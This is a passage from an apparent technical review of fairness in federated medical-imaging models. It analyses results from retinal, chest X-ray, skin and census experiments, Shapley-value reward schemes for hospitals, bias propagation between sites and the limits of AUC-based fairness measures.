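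The results vary widely, as expected with so few people. At site 3, FedHEAL's AUC for Spanish speakers is 43.2, which is worse than chance, while FedAvg's AUC for the same patients is 85.3. The two methods' overall AUCs are almost identical, at 75.4 and 75.5. Results for Hispanic patients also vary widely. PromptFL's AUC for them on OCT scans is 67.2 at site 2 and 99.0 at site 3. The site 3 figure is implausibly high for a screening model, and a hospital that took it at face value would badly overrate the model.

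This noise affects the main result through ES-AUC. In the language experiment on OCT scans, FedOTP has an overall AUC of 74.8 at site 3 but an ES-AUC of 60.1. The group AUCs are 74.4 for English speakers, 87.5 for Spanish speakers and 86.2 for speakers of other languages. The ES-AUC is low because the minorities, with only a handful of patients, did much better than the majority, although the score could be mistaken for a sign of serious unfairness to a minority.

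*GlaucomaMarker* (2026) uses a better measure of uncertainty for its glaucoma model's AUC and ES-AUC by gender, race and age. It resamples the test patients with replacement 10,000 times, recomputes each figure every time as an average over three training runs, and reports the range that covers 95% of the results. The range is therefore wider when a group has few patients.

The ranges for different groups overlapped, and *GlaucomaMarker* concludes that performance was similar across groups, but overlap is weak evidence of equality. For example, two groups with AUCs of 80 and 86, each with a standard error of 2, would have overlapping ranges of 76 to 84 and 82 to 90. The difference of 6 would still be more than twice its standard error of 2.8.

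### Joining compared with training alone

In their one comparison with local-only training, Li and colleagues trained FairLoRA separately at each of the three sites and then as a federation. The federated model had higher overall AUC, ES-AUC and AUC for each racial group at every site, with average gains of 1 to 3 points.

Li and colleagues made this comparison only for FairLoRA, across racial groups and on fundus images. They did not repeat it for FedAvg, OCT scans, or the language and ethnicity experiments, where the groups are smallest. Their result tables also do not include pooled training, so it is unknown how much performance is lost by keeping the records at separate sites.

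A gain of 1 to 3 points is also close to the smallest the test can detect. According to Emir and colleagues' figures, reliably detecting a 2-point difference takes at least 909 sick and 909 healthy test patients, but each site here has about 1,100 test patients in total. The gains at all three sites together are better evidence than the gain at any one of them. For a group that makes up a tenth of a site's patients, a gain of this size could easily be due to chance.

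The result may not carry over to other methods or hospitals. FairLoRA trains only a few parameters on top of a pretrained network, so it needs less data than a method that retrains the whole network. A site training FedAvg's network alone would probably do worse, and would gain more from federated training. The sites are also unusually alike because every patient came from the same hospital, so other sites' images are almost as useful as a site's own. Hospitals with different cameras might gain less accuracy from federated training, or lose some. If the sites are roughly equal in size, none resembles a small hospital with a few hundred patients, which has the most to gain from other hospitals' data and the least influence on the averaged model.

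### Judging by the worst-off group

*Fair-FedMOE*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, also trains on retinal images with separate components for patient groups, but the sites send their models to the server only once. This "one-shot" training reduces communication, and each hospital has to approve only one exchange. It also makes client drift a bigger problem, because each site finishes training on its own data and no later round brings the models closer together. According to *Fair-FedMOE*, conflicts between these models widen the gaps between patient groups when the server averages the models.

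During local training, the method sends each image to one of several *experts*, sub-networks that specialise in a patient group. It chooses the expert using *prototypes*, learned reference points that represent what a group's images have in common. In FairLoRA the groups share their patterns of change and differ only in strength, whereas here each group has its own expert, so that training on one group does not interfere with another. When the server combines the models, it compares the sites' prototypes, uses their similarity to set personalised averaging weights, and filters out conflicting updates. *Fair-FedMOE* reports consistent gains in fairness without a loss of accuracy on retinal datasets covering several diseases and types of image.

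It also proposes a new measure, RES-AUC, which builds on the AUC of the worst-served group. The measure is inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off. Its stated advantage is that it stays stable as the number of groups increases, whereas ES-AUC falls.

Across language groups at site 3 on OCT scans, the lowest group AUC is 74.4 for FedOTP and 43.2 for FedHEAL, although their ES-AUCs of 60.1 and 54.3 make them look almost equally unfair. Only FedHEAL fails a group completely, but this result comes from a few Spanish-speaking patients and may be unreliable.

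The results for race also look different when methods are compared by lowest group AUC. On fundus images, FairLoRA has a clear lead in overall AUC but not in lowest group AUC. Its lowest group AUC is 72.7 at site 2 and 71.0 at site 3, compared with 71.9 and 71.2 for FedAvg and 70.1 and 72.5 for PromptFL. On OCT scans FairLoRA keeps its lead, with lowest group AUCs of 78.3 and 78.8, about 5 points above those of the next-best method.

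A worst-group measure tends to be too low when groups are small, because it takes the lowest of several noisy numbers. If a model has a true AUC of 80 for each of three groups, and each group has 18 test patients, the lowest measured AUC will be about 71 on average, even though the model is fair. Adding more small groups lowers it further. The stability of RES-AUC therefore depends on how many patients the smallest groups have, and some groups in FairFedMed-Oph have too few.

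### Other retinal studies

FairFedMed-Oph does not show how the shared model would perform on a common set of test patients. In *FedMedICL*, Alhamoud and colleagues tested simulated hospitals both on local patients and on a held-out set with a broad patient mix. One of their six datasets, PAPILA, consists of retinal photographs for glaucoma diagnosis, and its simulated sites differ in patient age. They found that image contrast differs significantly between PAPILA's age groups. A site with mostly older patients therefore has images that look different, even if every site uses the same camera, and a model can do worse there because of that difference.

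Studies with real hospitals are closer to practice but harder to interpret. *Reverse translation of artificial intelligence in glaucoma*, a review, describes a study by Christopher and colleagues that successfully trained federated glaucoma models on data from two institutions with distinct racial populations. If a model did worse at one institution, the cause could be the patients, the equipment or the doctors who made the diagnoses. Separating these causes would require enough patients of both populations at each institution. The Boston division avoids this problem.

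*Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence*, another review, reports that most federated work on the eye concerns diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes. It says the screening programmes involved differ in how common the disease is, when they refer patients to a specialist, how they grade images and which cameras they use. All of these vary along with the patients' demographics. The Boston sites are parts of one hospital, so the only one of these differences they could have is in how common the disease is.

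## Chest imaging across institutions

FairFedMed-Chest, the chest X-ray part of the benchmark by Li and colleagues, uses images from two hospitals instead of splitting one hospital's images into sites. Li and colleagues drew 10,000 images from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford Hospital in California, and 10,000 from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They treated each sample as a site. The CheXpert site has a larger share of White and younger patients, while the MIMIC site has more Asian patients and more women. They chose the images so that 40.5% at each site count as diseased.

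### What equal prevalence rules out

Disease prevalence is 40.5% at both hospitals, which rules out two problems. Networks can often tell which hospital took an X-ray, so if disease were more common at one site, a shared model could do well on a mixed test set just by recognising the hospital. The two hospitals would also differ in accuracy and in the share of patients flagged simply because one had more sick patients.

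The 40.5% applies to each site as a whole, not to each patient group within it. If the disease is more common among a site's older patients, a model can still do better than chance there by recognising age alone.

Choosing images by diagnosis also makes the model's probabilities wrong for most real hospitals, and the AUC does not reveal this. If 10% of a hospital's patients have the disease, a patient with a predicted risk of 50% has an actual risk of about 14%.

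*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for MIMIC-CXR, which resamples the test images to make the demographic groups equal in size while keeping prevalence constant. Differences in prevalence therefore cannot cause a gap in AUC. A gap may still have causes outside the model, such as labelling errors or the stage of disease at which patients come to hospital.

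Even with prevalence fixed, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR differ in their patients, their scanners and the way their radiologists write reports. Reporting style matters because software extracts the disease labels from the reports, and by one estimate about 7.4% of CheXpert's labels are wrong. With only two sites, a comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences.

### Results for patient groups at MIMIC-CXR

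The table gives AUCs at the MIMIC site with the ViT-B/16 image network. The overall AUC and ES-AUC are from the experiment on race.

| Method | Overall | ES-AUC | Asian / Black / White | Men / women | Under 60 / 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFL | 78.7 | 70.8 | 78.4 / 70.9 / 81.7 | 76.6 / 80.7 | 80.8 / 75.4 |
| FedOTP | 78.3 | 70.3 | 77.8 / 70.7 / 81.5 | 76.1 / 80.3 | 79.8 / 74.4 |
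| ViTAdapter | 80.0 | 70.0 | 79.7 / 69.3 / 83.3 | 80.3 / 79.7 | 81.5 / 78.3 |
| FairLoRA | 84.2 | 81.2 | 83.9 / 82.3 / 85.6 | 82.5 / 83.8 | 86.3 / 81.6 |

Under PromptFL, Black patients have an AUC almost 11 points below that of White patients. FairLoRA, which adjusts the image network slightly for each patient group, reduces the gap to 3.3 points. It raises the AUC of all three groups, by 11.4 points for Black patients, 5.5 for Asian patients and 3.9 for White patients. This is a better result than on fundus images, where FairLoRA had a lower AUC for Black patients than FedAvg. The equal opportunity difference between racial groups also falls, from 21.1 points under PromptFL to 6.4 under FairLoRA.

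FairLoRA is much less effective at reducing the age gap. Its AUC is 4.7 points higher for patients under 60 than for older patients, compared with gaps of 5.4 points for PromptFL and 3.2 for ViTAdapter.

The gain for Black patients is probably too large to be due to chance. Li and colleagues report splitting their data 80% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, which adds up to 110%, so the test set could have 1,000 or 2,000 images per site. If 15% of those images are from Black patients, the standard error of an AUC of 71 is about 3 points for the larger test set and 4 for the smaller. The gain is about three times the standard error. But the remaining 3.3-point gap between Black and White patients under FairLoRA could easily be due to chance.

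### The missing baselines

On chest X-rays, Li and colleagues compared FairLoRA only with PromptFL, FedOTP and ViTAdapter. They did not run FedAvg or FedHEAL, the two methods that retrain the whole network, or try local-only or pooled training. They compared joining the federation with training alone only on eye images.

Without FedAvg results, it is unclear whether the large racial gap comes from federated training or from the network that the baselines share. All three baselines use CLIP's frozen image network, which was trained on everyday pictures. On fundus images at site 2, FedAvg had a much higher AUC for Black patients than PromptFL did. The choice of image network seems to matter on chest X-rays too. When Li and colleagues replaced ViT-B/16 with ResNet50, an older design, FedOTP's mean AUC over the two sites was 74.0 for Black patients and 73.8 for White patients. The gap closed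 mostly because the model became worse for White patients.

Without a comparison to local-only training, it is unclear whether Black patients at the MIMIC site benefited from CheXpert's data. The rise from 70.9 to 82.3 is a difference between two federated methods. The MIMIC site has 7,000 or 8,000 training images, and FairLoRA trained on those alone might have done just as well. The table can help a hospital choose between federated methods, but not decide whether to join a federation.

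### Measuring each hospital's part in the bias

In *Reward Systems for Trustworthy Medical Federated Learning*, Pandl, Leiser and colleagues (2025) used FedAvg on 223,414 images from CheXpert, 377,095 from MIMIC-CXR and 112,120 from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection, though they too had no local-only baseline. They split each collection into two simulated hospitals. Because both halves of a collection have the same scanners and labelling practice, they could change the patient mix without changing those, which is impossible in FairFedMed-Chest.

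They split each collection's patients into halves by sex in four ways: both halves kept the collection's original mix, both had equal numbers of women and men, one had 75% women and the other 75% men, or one had only women and the other only men. They did the same for age, using the youngest 30% and the oldest 30% of scans in each collection. The young group included patients up to about 38 at NIH and 52 elsewhere, and the old group started at about 57 at NIH and 71 elsewhere. Each of the six hospitals had 35,000 scans in the experiments on sex and 26,000 in those on age, so FedAvg gave them equal weight. The model predicted seven diseases and a "no finding" label.

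Pandl and colleagues define the model's *bias* as its AUC for women minus its AUC for men, or its AUC for young patients minus its AUC for old ones. To divide this bias among the hospitals, they use the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for sharing out a joint result among partners. It is the average change that a hospital $i$ makes by joining a group $S$ of the others:

$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{S} \frac{U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}}$$

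Here $N$ is the number of hospitals and $U(S)$ is the bias of the model that group $S$ would train. The denominator gives each group size equal weight. The same formula gives a hospital's contribution to accuracy if $U$ is the gain in AUC over chance.

Suppose one hospital treats only women and another only men, and that a model trained on the women's hospital alone has a bias of +4 points, one trained on the men's hospital alone has −2, and one trained on both has +1. The women's hospital adds 4 when it comes first and 3 when it joins the men's hospital, so its value is the average, 3.5. The men's hospital adds −2 when it comes first and −3 when it joins the women's hospital, so its value is −2.5. The two values sum to the joint bias of +1.

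Six hospitals can form 63 possible groups, and training a network for each would take a lot of computation, so Pandl and colleagues trained one only for the full federation. They used this network to turn each image into a list of features, and each hospital then fitted a logistic regression to the features of its own images. Combining these small models approximates the model of any group, and testing all 63 groups took less than five seconds. However, even a group without hospital A uses features from a network trained on A's images. The values therefore mostly measure a hospital's effect on the last step of the model and don't capture its effect on the features.

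The model performed better for women than for men and better for young than for old patients in every experiment, and the age bias was about seven times as large as the sex bias. Hospitals with a larger share of one sex or age group pushed the bias further in that group's favour. In the most extreme split by sex, every single-sex hospital pushed the bias towards the sex it treated. The paper is inconsistent about age. Its text reports that all hospitals pushed the bias towards younger patients, but its summary table shows that the direction differed between hospitals in the extreme split.

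How Pandl and colleagues divided patients among hospitals had little effect on the final model, although individual hospitals pushed it in opposite directions. The overall AUC was 81.6 in all four divisions by sex, and the age bias did not differ significantly between the four divisions by age. This is expected, because the FedAvg objective depends on each group's share of all patients and not on which hospital they attend. The bias in favour of women did rise significantly when the original mix was changed to equal numbers of women and men. This also follows from the objective, because women make up 41% of CheXpert's scans, 44% of NIH's and 47% of MIMIC's, so equal numbers give them more weight. Client drift could have made the division matter more, but the hospitals averaged their models after every pass through the data and all started from a pretrained network.

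### Paying hospitals to reduce bias

To reward hospitals for taking part, Pandl and colleagues began with a pool of 60 units of money for accuracy. A hospital's reward is its contribution to the AUC, divided by the maximum possible gain of 50 points over chance, times 60. A contribution of 5.9 points earns about 7.1 units. Whatever is left goes back to the funder, or to the hospitals if they paid for the pool.

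Paying hospitals only for accuracy can disadvantage those whose patients the model already serves badly. In the extreme division by age, the MIMIC hospital with only young patients earned 7.6 units and the one with only old patients earned 7.0. Pandl and colleagues worry that a poorer hospital may then buy worse equipment, which would harm the same patients again.

They therefore added a second kind of pool for reducing bias. Let $w$ be the hospital that adds most to the bias in its overall direction. With $P$ the size of the pool and $U$ the bias of the full federation's model, hospital $i$ receives

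$$R_i = \frac{\varphi_w - \varphi_i}{\sum_j (\varphi_w - \varphi_j)} \cdot P\,(1 - |U|).$$

Hospital $w$ gets nothing, and the others get more the further their contribution is from $w$'s. In the extreme division by age, the hospitals with only old patients received 9.6, 9.7 and 22.1 units, and those with only young patients received 2.2, 4.0 and 9.2. Together they received 56.8 of the 60 units, which implies an age bias of about 5 points of AUC.

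With the original mix of patients and three reward pools (accuracy, sex bias and age bias), the hospitals from one collection earned the least for accuracy but the most overall. The paper lists them as the CheXpert hospitals, but it seems to have swapped CheXpert and NIH in its reward results. The formula gives NIH 5.0 units for its contributions to accuracy and CheXpert 7.0, but the paper prints 5.0 for CheXpert and 7.0 for NIH. The published total for the top-earning hospitals is 24.9 units each, although the three parts add up to 30.0. These hospitals earn the most with either total, but the exact sums are unreliable.

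Under the scheme, hospitals learn their reward only after training, and Pandl and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital can hardly predict whether the final model will favour its patients. A hospital that helped pay for the pool could lose money because its scanner differs from the others.

The bias reward also depends very little on the size of the bias. In the two-hospital example, the men's hospital would receive the whole payout even if the two contributions differed by only a hundredth of a point. In the extreme division by sex, the payouts imply a bias of only about 0.2 points of AUC, yet the men-only hospitals received 10.7 to 12.4 units each and the women-only hospitals 7.7 to 9.1.

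A hospital can also reduce the gap by making the model worse for the favoured group. If the model performs better for women, a hospital that mislabels women's scans lowers the AUC for women, shrinks the bias and may earn more from the bias pool. Pandl and colleagues tested mislabelling only for the accuracy pool and only with random errors. When three of the six hospitals had up to 7.5% of their labels flipped, their rewards fell from 6.9, 5.2 and 7.0 units to 6.1, 3.0 and 5.9. Real errors in radiology labels may instead be concentrated in particular patient groups.

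The choice of measure determines which hospitals receive the money. An earlier study that Pandl and colleagues cite trained pooled models on a combination of these collections and compared sensitivity, the share of sick patients that a model flags. Sensitivity was higher for men in four of seven diseases and for older patients in five of seven, the opposite of the AUC result. Both results can be true because, if older patients get higher scores on average, more of the sick ones pass a common cut-off, even if the model is bad at ranking sick and healthy older patients. A reward based on AUC would then go to hospitals with many older patients, for whom sensitivity is already higher.

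### Training on women only

Earlier work on chest CT had also found a link between the patients a model learns from and the patients it serves well. Lee, Kelly and colleagues (2023), in *AI Models Close to your Chest*, collected chest CT scans of more than 10,000 patients from 21 hospitals on five continents. The models' task was to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonias and from normal lungs. The federated model averaged 80% accuracy across the hospitals' test sets, weighted by size, while the best model from a single hospital averaged 65%. The single-hospital model was at a disadvantage in this comparison because most of its test patients came from other hospitals.

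Lee and colleagues then repeated the federated training with only women, only patients under 55 and only patients aged 55 or over. At the single hospital held out of training, accuracy was higher for patients like those in training, and training on women gave much better results for women. They show these results as curves and give no numbers in the text.

The experiment fits the finding of Pandl and colleagues, but it does not show that women need a separate model. A model trained only on women may be more accurate for women than for men, yet less accurate for women than a model trained on everybody, which has about twice as many scans to learn from. The test patients may also differ in more than sex. At the Turkish hospital in the study, women were 44% of the COVID-19 patients and 61% of the people with normal lungs, and the average age was 57 for the COVID-19 patients and 32 for the people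 with normal lungs. If normal lungs are easier to recognise, a model will be more accurate for women at such a hospital even if it is no better at recognising COVID-19 in them.

### Gaps from image appearance alone

Naseer and Butt (2026), in *MedFL-Stress*, made hospitals differ by changing only how their images look. The task was to outline brain tumours in MRI scans. They measured success with the *Dice coefficient*, which compares the area $A$ that the model outlines with the area $B$ that an expert outlined:

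$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The Dice coefficient is 0 if the area marked by the model and the area marked by the expert do not overlap, and 1 if they match exactly. If the expert marks 100 pixels, the model marks 80, and 72 pixels are marked by both, the coefficient is 144/180, or 0.80. A Dice point is 0.01.

Naseer and Butt divided the patients in BraTS 2020, a public collection, among four simulated hospitals. To imitate differences between scanners, they altered the contrast of the images at one hospital, shifted and scaled the brightness at another, and added noise and blur at a third. They left the fourth hospital's images unchanged. The hospitals trained a network for ten rounds, with one pass through their data per round.

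With the strongest changes to the images, FedAvg had a Dice score of 0.816 at the best hospital and 0.731 at the worst, a gap of 8.5 points. The hospital with unchanged images did best in every round. FedBN, a variant of FedAvg, raised the worst hospital's score to 0.766 and reduced the gap to 5.0 points. It shares most of the network but keeps separate *batch normalisation* statistics for each hospital, the means and variances used to rescale the network's internal signals. A hospital with unusually bright or noisy images can then correct for them locally, whereas FedAvg applies the same averaged correction at every hospital.

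The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The results come from a single training run, and Naseer and Butt do not report the gap between the hospitals when no images are changed, so part of the 8.5 points may reflect harder tumours at one hospital. FedAvg's reported mean Dice of 0.816 also equals its best hospital's score, which is impossible when the hospitals' scores differ, and another of their tables gives FedAvg's best mean under the strongest changes as 0.792. That table does support the image changes as the cause, since the best mean falls steadily from 0.818 with no changes to 0.792 with the strongest.

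Chest X-rays vary in contrast, brightness and noise from one hospital to the next. A model that does worse at a hospital with many Black or older patients may do so because of the hospital's machines. In that case, a method that adapts the model to patient groups, such as FairLoRA, will not necessarily help, but one that adapts it to each hospital's images, such as FedBN, may.

In FairFedMed-Chest, all four methods have lower AUCs for women at the CheXpert site than at the MIMIC site, and the patient mix does not easily explain this gap. At MIMIC, all four methods have higher AUCs for White patients than for Black or Asian patients, and higher AUCs for patients under 60 than for older ones. CheXpert has more White and more younger patients, so its mix should produce higher AUCs. FairLoRA's AUC for women is 81.1 at CheXpert and 83.8 at MIMIC, and ViTAdapter's is 77.2 and 79.7. For PromptFL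 and FedOTP, the difference is between 4 and 9 points, depending on whether one uses the figures for each site or the published averages, which do not agree. Differences in scanners, labelling errors or how ill the women were could all contribute, but two hospitals are too few to separate these causes.

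## Skin lesion images from four centres, and how bias spreads between sites

Li and colleagues did not check whether either hospital in their chest X-ray benchmark would have done better alone. Chang and Shokri (2023) had already made that comparison on skin images in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*. Their federated model was less accurate at every centre than the model that centre trained alone, and it had a larger accuracy gap between women and men. Their explanation, based mostly on census records, is that a few sites with biased models pass the bias to the other sites through averaging.

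### The skin experiment

ISIC 2019 is a public collection of dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of moles and other marks on the skin. The task is to sort them into diagnoses, of which melanoma is the most dangerous. *FLamby* (Ogier du Terrail, Ayed and colleagues, 2022), a suite of seven medical datasets for federated research, divides 23,247 of these images among six sites by where they came from. Chang and Shokri kept the four sites with more than 1,900 images each. From each site they drew 1,500 images at random for training and 400 for validation, so FedAvg weighted the sites equally. They trained an image network called EfficientNet, repeated the experiment four times, and used sex as the patient characteristic.

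The four "centres" belong to three institutions. Centre 1 is in Barcelona, centres 2 and 3 are two imaging machines in Vienna, and centre 4 is an Australian practice. *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare* (Tupper and Gagné, 2025) explains that the images come from clinics in Spain, Austria, Australia and the United States, and that the benchmark splits the Austrian images by machine. Ordinary moles make up 34% of the images at centre 1, 94% at centre 2, 55% at centre 3 and 36% at centre 4, according to counts in *Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew* (Leclercq, Bougleux and colleagues, 2026). The experiment measures gaps between the sexes, but its sites differ mainly in disease mix and equipment.

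The table gives accuracy and the gap in accuracy between the sexes, in percentage points, with the standard deviation over the four runs.

| Centre | Local-only: accuracy | Local-only: gap | FedAvg: accuracy | FedAvg: gap | Pooled: accuracy | Pooled: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8 ± 0.8 | 2.4 ± 1.8 | 54.6 ± 11.7 | 5.6 ± 4.4 | 67.2 ± 5.6 | 3.3 ± 1.6 |
| 2 | 97.2 ± 0.9 | 1.3 ± 0.7 | 90.8 ± 11.8 | 4.7 ± 5.8 | 97.3 ± 0.7 | 1.1 ± 1.1 |
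| 3 | 77.0 ± 2.4 | 6.0 ± 4.0 | 70.2 ± 10.8 | 13.0 ± 2.5 | 78.2 ± 2.0 | 6.0 ± 3.2 |
| 4 | 71.7 ± 5.7 | 1.9 ± 0.6 | 53.6 ± 10.8 | 6.6 ± 2.7 | 72.5 ± 1.9 | 5.6 ± 4.9 |

At centre 1, accuracy fell from 65.8% to 54.6% when the centre joined federated training, and the gap between the sexes rose from 2.4 to 5.6 points. Averaged over the centres, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 67.3% and the gap rose from 2.9 to 7.5 points. Pooled training on the same 6,000 images reached 78.8%, slightly above local-only training, with a gap of 4.0 points. The decline therefore came from training on each centre's images separately and averaging the results, not from the images themselves. Chang and Shokri suspect client drift.

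High accuracy is easy to reach at centre 2, where a model that called every lesion a mole would be right about 94% of the time. FedAvg's accuracy there was lower, at 90.8%.

### Testing the skin result

The FedAvg runs varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points over four runs, so the average has a standard error of about 6 points. The drop in accuracy is about two standard errors at centre 1 (11 points), about three at centre 4 (18 points), and about one each at centres 2 and 3. These four drops are not independent evidence, because each run produced a single shared model. One failed run would lower accuracy at all four centres at once, which fits the nearly identical standard deviations.

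Instability of this size is normal for the benchmark's standard settings, which Chang and Shokri followed. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) quotes the published FedAvg result on all six sites as 53.4%, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points. Malkani reran the original code twice and got 63.9% and 59.1%. Malkani also found that the default of nine training rounds stops FedAvg before it has finished improving. Chang and Shokri do not give their number of rounds for the skin images, but an undertrained and unstable model would explain both the low accuracy and the spread. With such a model, the reported accuracy would also depend on which round was chosen, a problem that also occurs with hospital records.

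The gaps between the sexes are even less certain. If a centre's 400 validation images show 200 women and 200 men, then at an accuracy of 65.8%, the standard error is 3.4 points for each sex's accuracy and 4.7 points for the difference between them. The gap is an absolute difference, so a model equally accurate for both sexes would still have a measured gap of about 3.8 points on average. The local-only gap at centre 1 is smaller than that, and FedAvg's gap of 5.6 is not much larger. For centre 2, the same calculation gives an expected local-only gap of 1.3 points from chance alone, which matches the measured gap.

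Centre 3 is the exception, with a FedAvg gap of 13.0 points that is almost three standard errors from zero and varied little between runs. Local-only and pooled training both gave a gap of 6.0 points. The skin experiment is therefore decent evidence that FedAvg can make a gap worse at one centre, but weak evidence that it does so in general.

A single model trained on all the skin images doesn't seem to perform very differently for female and male patients. *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis* (2023) compared 11,661 images of female patients with 13,286 of male patients from ISIC, and the ordinary model had gaps of 0.59 points in AUC, 0.00 in accuracy and 1.54 in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each diagnosis). If FedAvg does create a gap of 13 points at one centre, most of it must have a cause other than the difficulty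 of the images.

### Fifty-one census sites

Chang and Shokri used US census records for their main experiments, with 51 sites, one for each state and Puerto Rico. Each site had 1,000 records for training and 2,000 for testing, enough to measure a gap much more precisely than the 400 skin images allow. A small neural network predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, has public health insurance, or has a job. They also trained a network to judge age from photographs of celebrities, which they divided among the sites at random.

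They measured fairness as the equalised odds difference, averaged over the sites' own test records. The table gives it in percentage points.

| Task and groups | Local-only | FedAvg | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 14.6 | 19.8 | 17.7 |
| Income, by race | 50.6 | 51.4 | 47.8 |
| Health insurance, by sex | 4.2 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Health insurance, by race | 22.6 | 16.1 | 17.0 |
| Employment, by sex | 9.2 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
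| Employment, by race | 37.4 | 23.7 | 24.3 |
| Age from photographs, by sex | 21.9 | 26.4 | 22.2 |

Joining the federation raised accuracy in every task, from 73.8% to 78.5% for income and from 68.3% to 70.9% for health insurance. This is the opposite of the skin result. For income, the gap between the sexes grew by about a third, so a site can gain accuracy and lose fairness at the same time. For health insurance, the gap between racial groups shrank by more than a quarter, and for employment both gaps shrank by more than a third.

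Chang and Shokri's main finding is that federated training produces more bias than pooled training. That holds for income and for the photographs, but in the four rows for health insurance and employment, FedAvg's gap is equal to the pooled one or smaller. Even for income by sex, the evidence against federated training in particular is weak. Pooled training already accounts for 3.1 of the 5.2 points by which the gap grew, and the remaining 2.1 points are less than the standard deviation of the pooled result over five runs (3.0). The evidence is stronger for the photographs, where the pooled gap is close to the local-only one and FedAvg's is about 4 points larger than both.

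The direction of the effect seems to depend on how much the sites differ. The shares of women and men vary from state to state in the income data, while the states are more alike in the health insurance and employment data. When sites are alike, much of the gap in a model trained on 1,000 records from one site probably comes from having too few people from small groups in the training data, so more records help. This is an inference from the table, in which pooled training also narrows those gaps.

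### How one site's bias reaches the others

The average over 51 sites hides large differences between them. For income, joining the federation increased the gap at most sites and reduced it at the others. Joining generally made models fairer at sites where local-only training produced large gaps, and less fair at sites where it produced small ones.

This pattern alone is weak evidence that bias spreads. The gain from joining is the local-only gap minus the federated gap, so a site whose local-only gap is too high by chance will also seem to gain more. Because every site receives the same model, the sites whose own models have the largest gaps will gain the most from almost any shared model.

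Chang and Shokri therefore also measured each site's effect on the others directly. In every round they averaged the sites' models twice, once with site $i$ and once without it, and tested both averages on the records of site $j$. With $\theta_t$ the average in round $t$, $\theta_{t,-i}$ the average without site $i$, $D_j$ the test records of site $j$ and $\Delta$ the fairness gap, the influence of site $i$ on site $j$ is

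$$I_{i,j} = \sum_{t} \left[ \Delta(\theta_{t,-i}, D_j) - \Delta(\theta_t, D_j) \right].$$

If leaving out one state raises another's gap from 20 to 21 points in some round, including the first state reduced the second's gap by one point, so that round adds +1 to the first state's influence. Sites with large gaps had a negative influence on the rest, and sites with small gaps had a positive one. The harm from the five most biased sites accumulated throughout training. This is better evidence because it measures a site's effect on other sites' records.

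In each round, local training lowers the model's gap at the least biased site and raises it at the most biased site. Averaging then raises the gap at the least biased site and lowers it at the most biased one. For example, if the network multiplies a person's sex by a weight, that weight might be 0.9 at one site, 0.2 at a second and 0.1 at a third after local training. If the sites are equal in size, the average is 0.4, so the shared model depends on sex less than the first site's own model did and more than the other two sites' models did. In the next round, local training moves the weight back towards each site's own value, and averaging undoes the change.

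Something close to this happened in the income model. Chang and Shokri used Integrated Gradients, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, and found that sex had the largest effect. It pushed predictions up for men and down for women, while the other inputs contributed about equally for both. Of the 1,792 parameters in the network's first layer, 104 (about 6%) act directly on the sex input. Local training at the most biased site enlarged these parameters, and training at the least biased site shrank them.

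They then changed only those 104 parameters in the finished model:

- Multiplying them by 0.1 cut the gap from 19.8 to 5 points, and accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 77.9%.
- Multiplying them by 10 raised the gap to 96 points, close to the maximum of 100, and accuracy fell to 67%.

Changing the other parameters of the first layer had little effect on the gap, so a federation with records like these needs only a small change to the model. Chang and Shokri got a similar result by weighting training records according to each person's sex and income. This cut the gap between the sexes from 19.8 to about 4.5 points, partly by making results worse for men, and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. The gap between racial groups did not change.

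Other federated methods did not solve the problem by themselves. FedProx, FedNova, FedOpt and Mime, which all modify FedAvg, left gaps of 19.9 to 20.3 points between the sexes. SCAFFOLD, which corrects for client drift, reduced the gap to 9.9 points, but its accuracy of 69.5% was below that of local-only training.

These findings don't directly explain the skin result. The income network receives a person's sex as an input, which is why a few parameters can encode it. A skin network receives only an image, and Chang and Shokri did not look for equivalent parameters in one. The closest comparison is the celebrity photograph network, which also receives only images and whose gap grew from 21.9 to 26.4 points. But sex may be hard to see in a magnified mole, unlike in a face. In their relabelling experiments, Jones and Glocker found that bias in the data harms one sex mainly where the network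 can recognise sex from the image.

### Equal ROC curves, unequal decisions

In an appendix, Chang and Shokri plotted the income model's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves for women and men. An ROC curve shows the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off, and the AUC is the area under it. The two curves hardly differed, but the equalised odds difference on the same task was 19.8 points. Someone comparing only the AUCs would have concluded that the model treated women and men alike.

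The two findings are compatible because a group's AUC depends only on the order of the scores within the group, as in the earlier example of four patients. A model that relies too heavily on sex raises every man's score by roughly the same amount, which leaves that order unchanged but puts more men above the common cut-off. A gap in AUC is therefore almost unable to detect bias propagation, at least in the form that Chang and Shokri traced through the 104 parameters.

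Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for healthy men and 1.5 for sick men, and 0.5 lower for women in each group. With a common cut-off of 0.75, the model flags 77% of sick men and 60% of sick women, and 23% of healthy men and 11% of healthy women. The equal opportunity difference is 17 percentage points, even though the AUC is 0.86 for both sexes.

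Lowering the cut-off for women to 0.25 would remove the difference completely, without retraining. If the AUCs are equal but the decisions differ between groups, the model can tell sick from healthy equally well in both groups, and the problem lies in the cut-off. If the AUCs differ, the model separates one group's patients less well, and moving the cut-off can't equalise both error rates unless the hospital accepts lower accuracy for the better-served group.

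*LoGoFair* (2025) corrects a federated model's outputs after training, with the goal of fairness both at each site and overall. A hospital that adjusts only its own cut-offs may close its own fairness gap but not the overall one.

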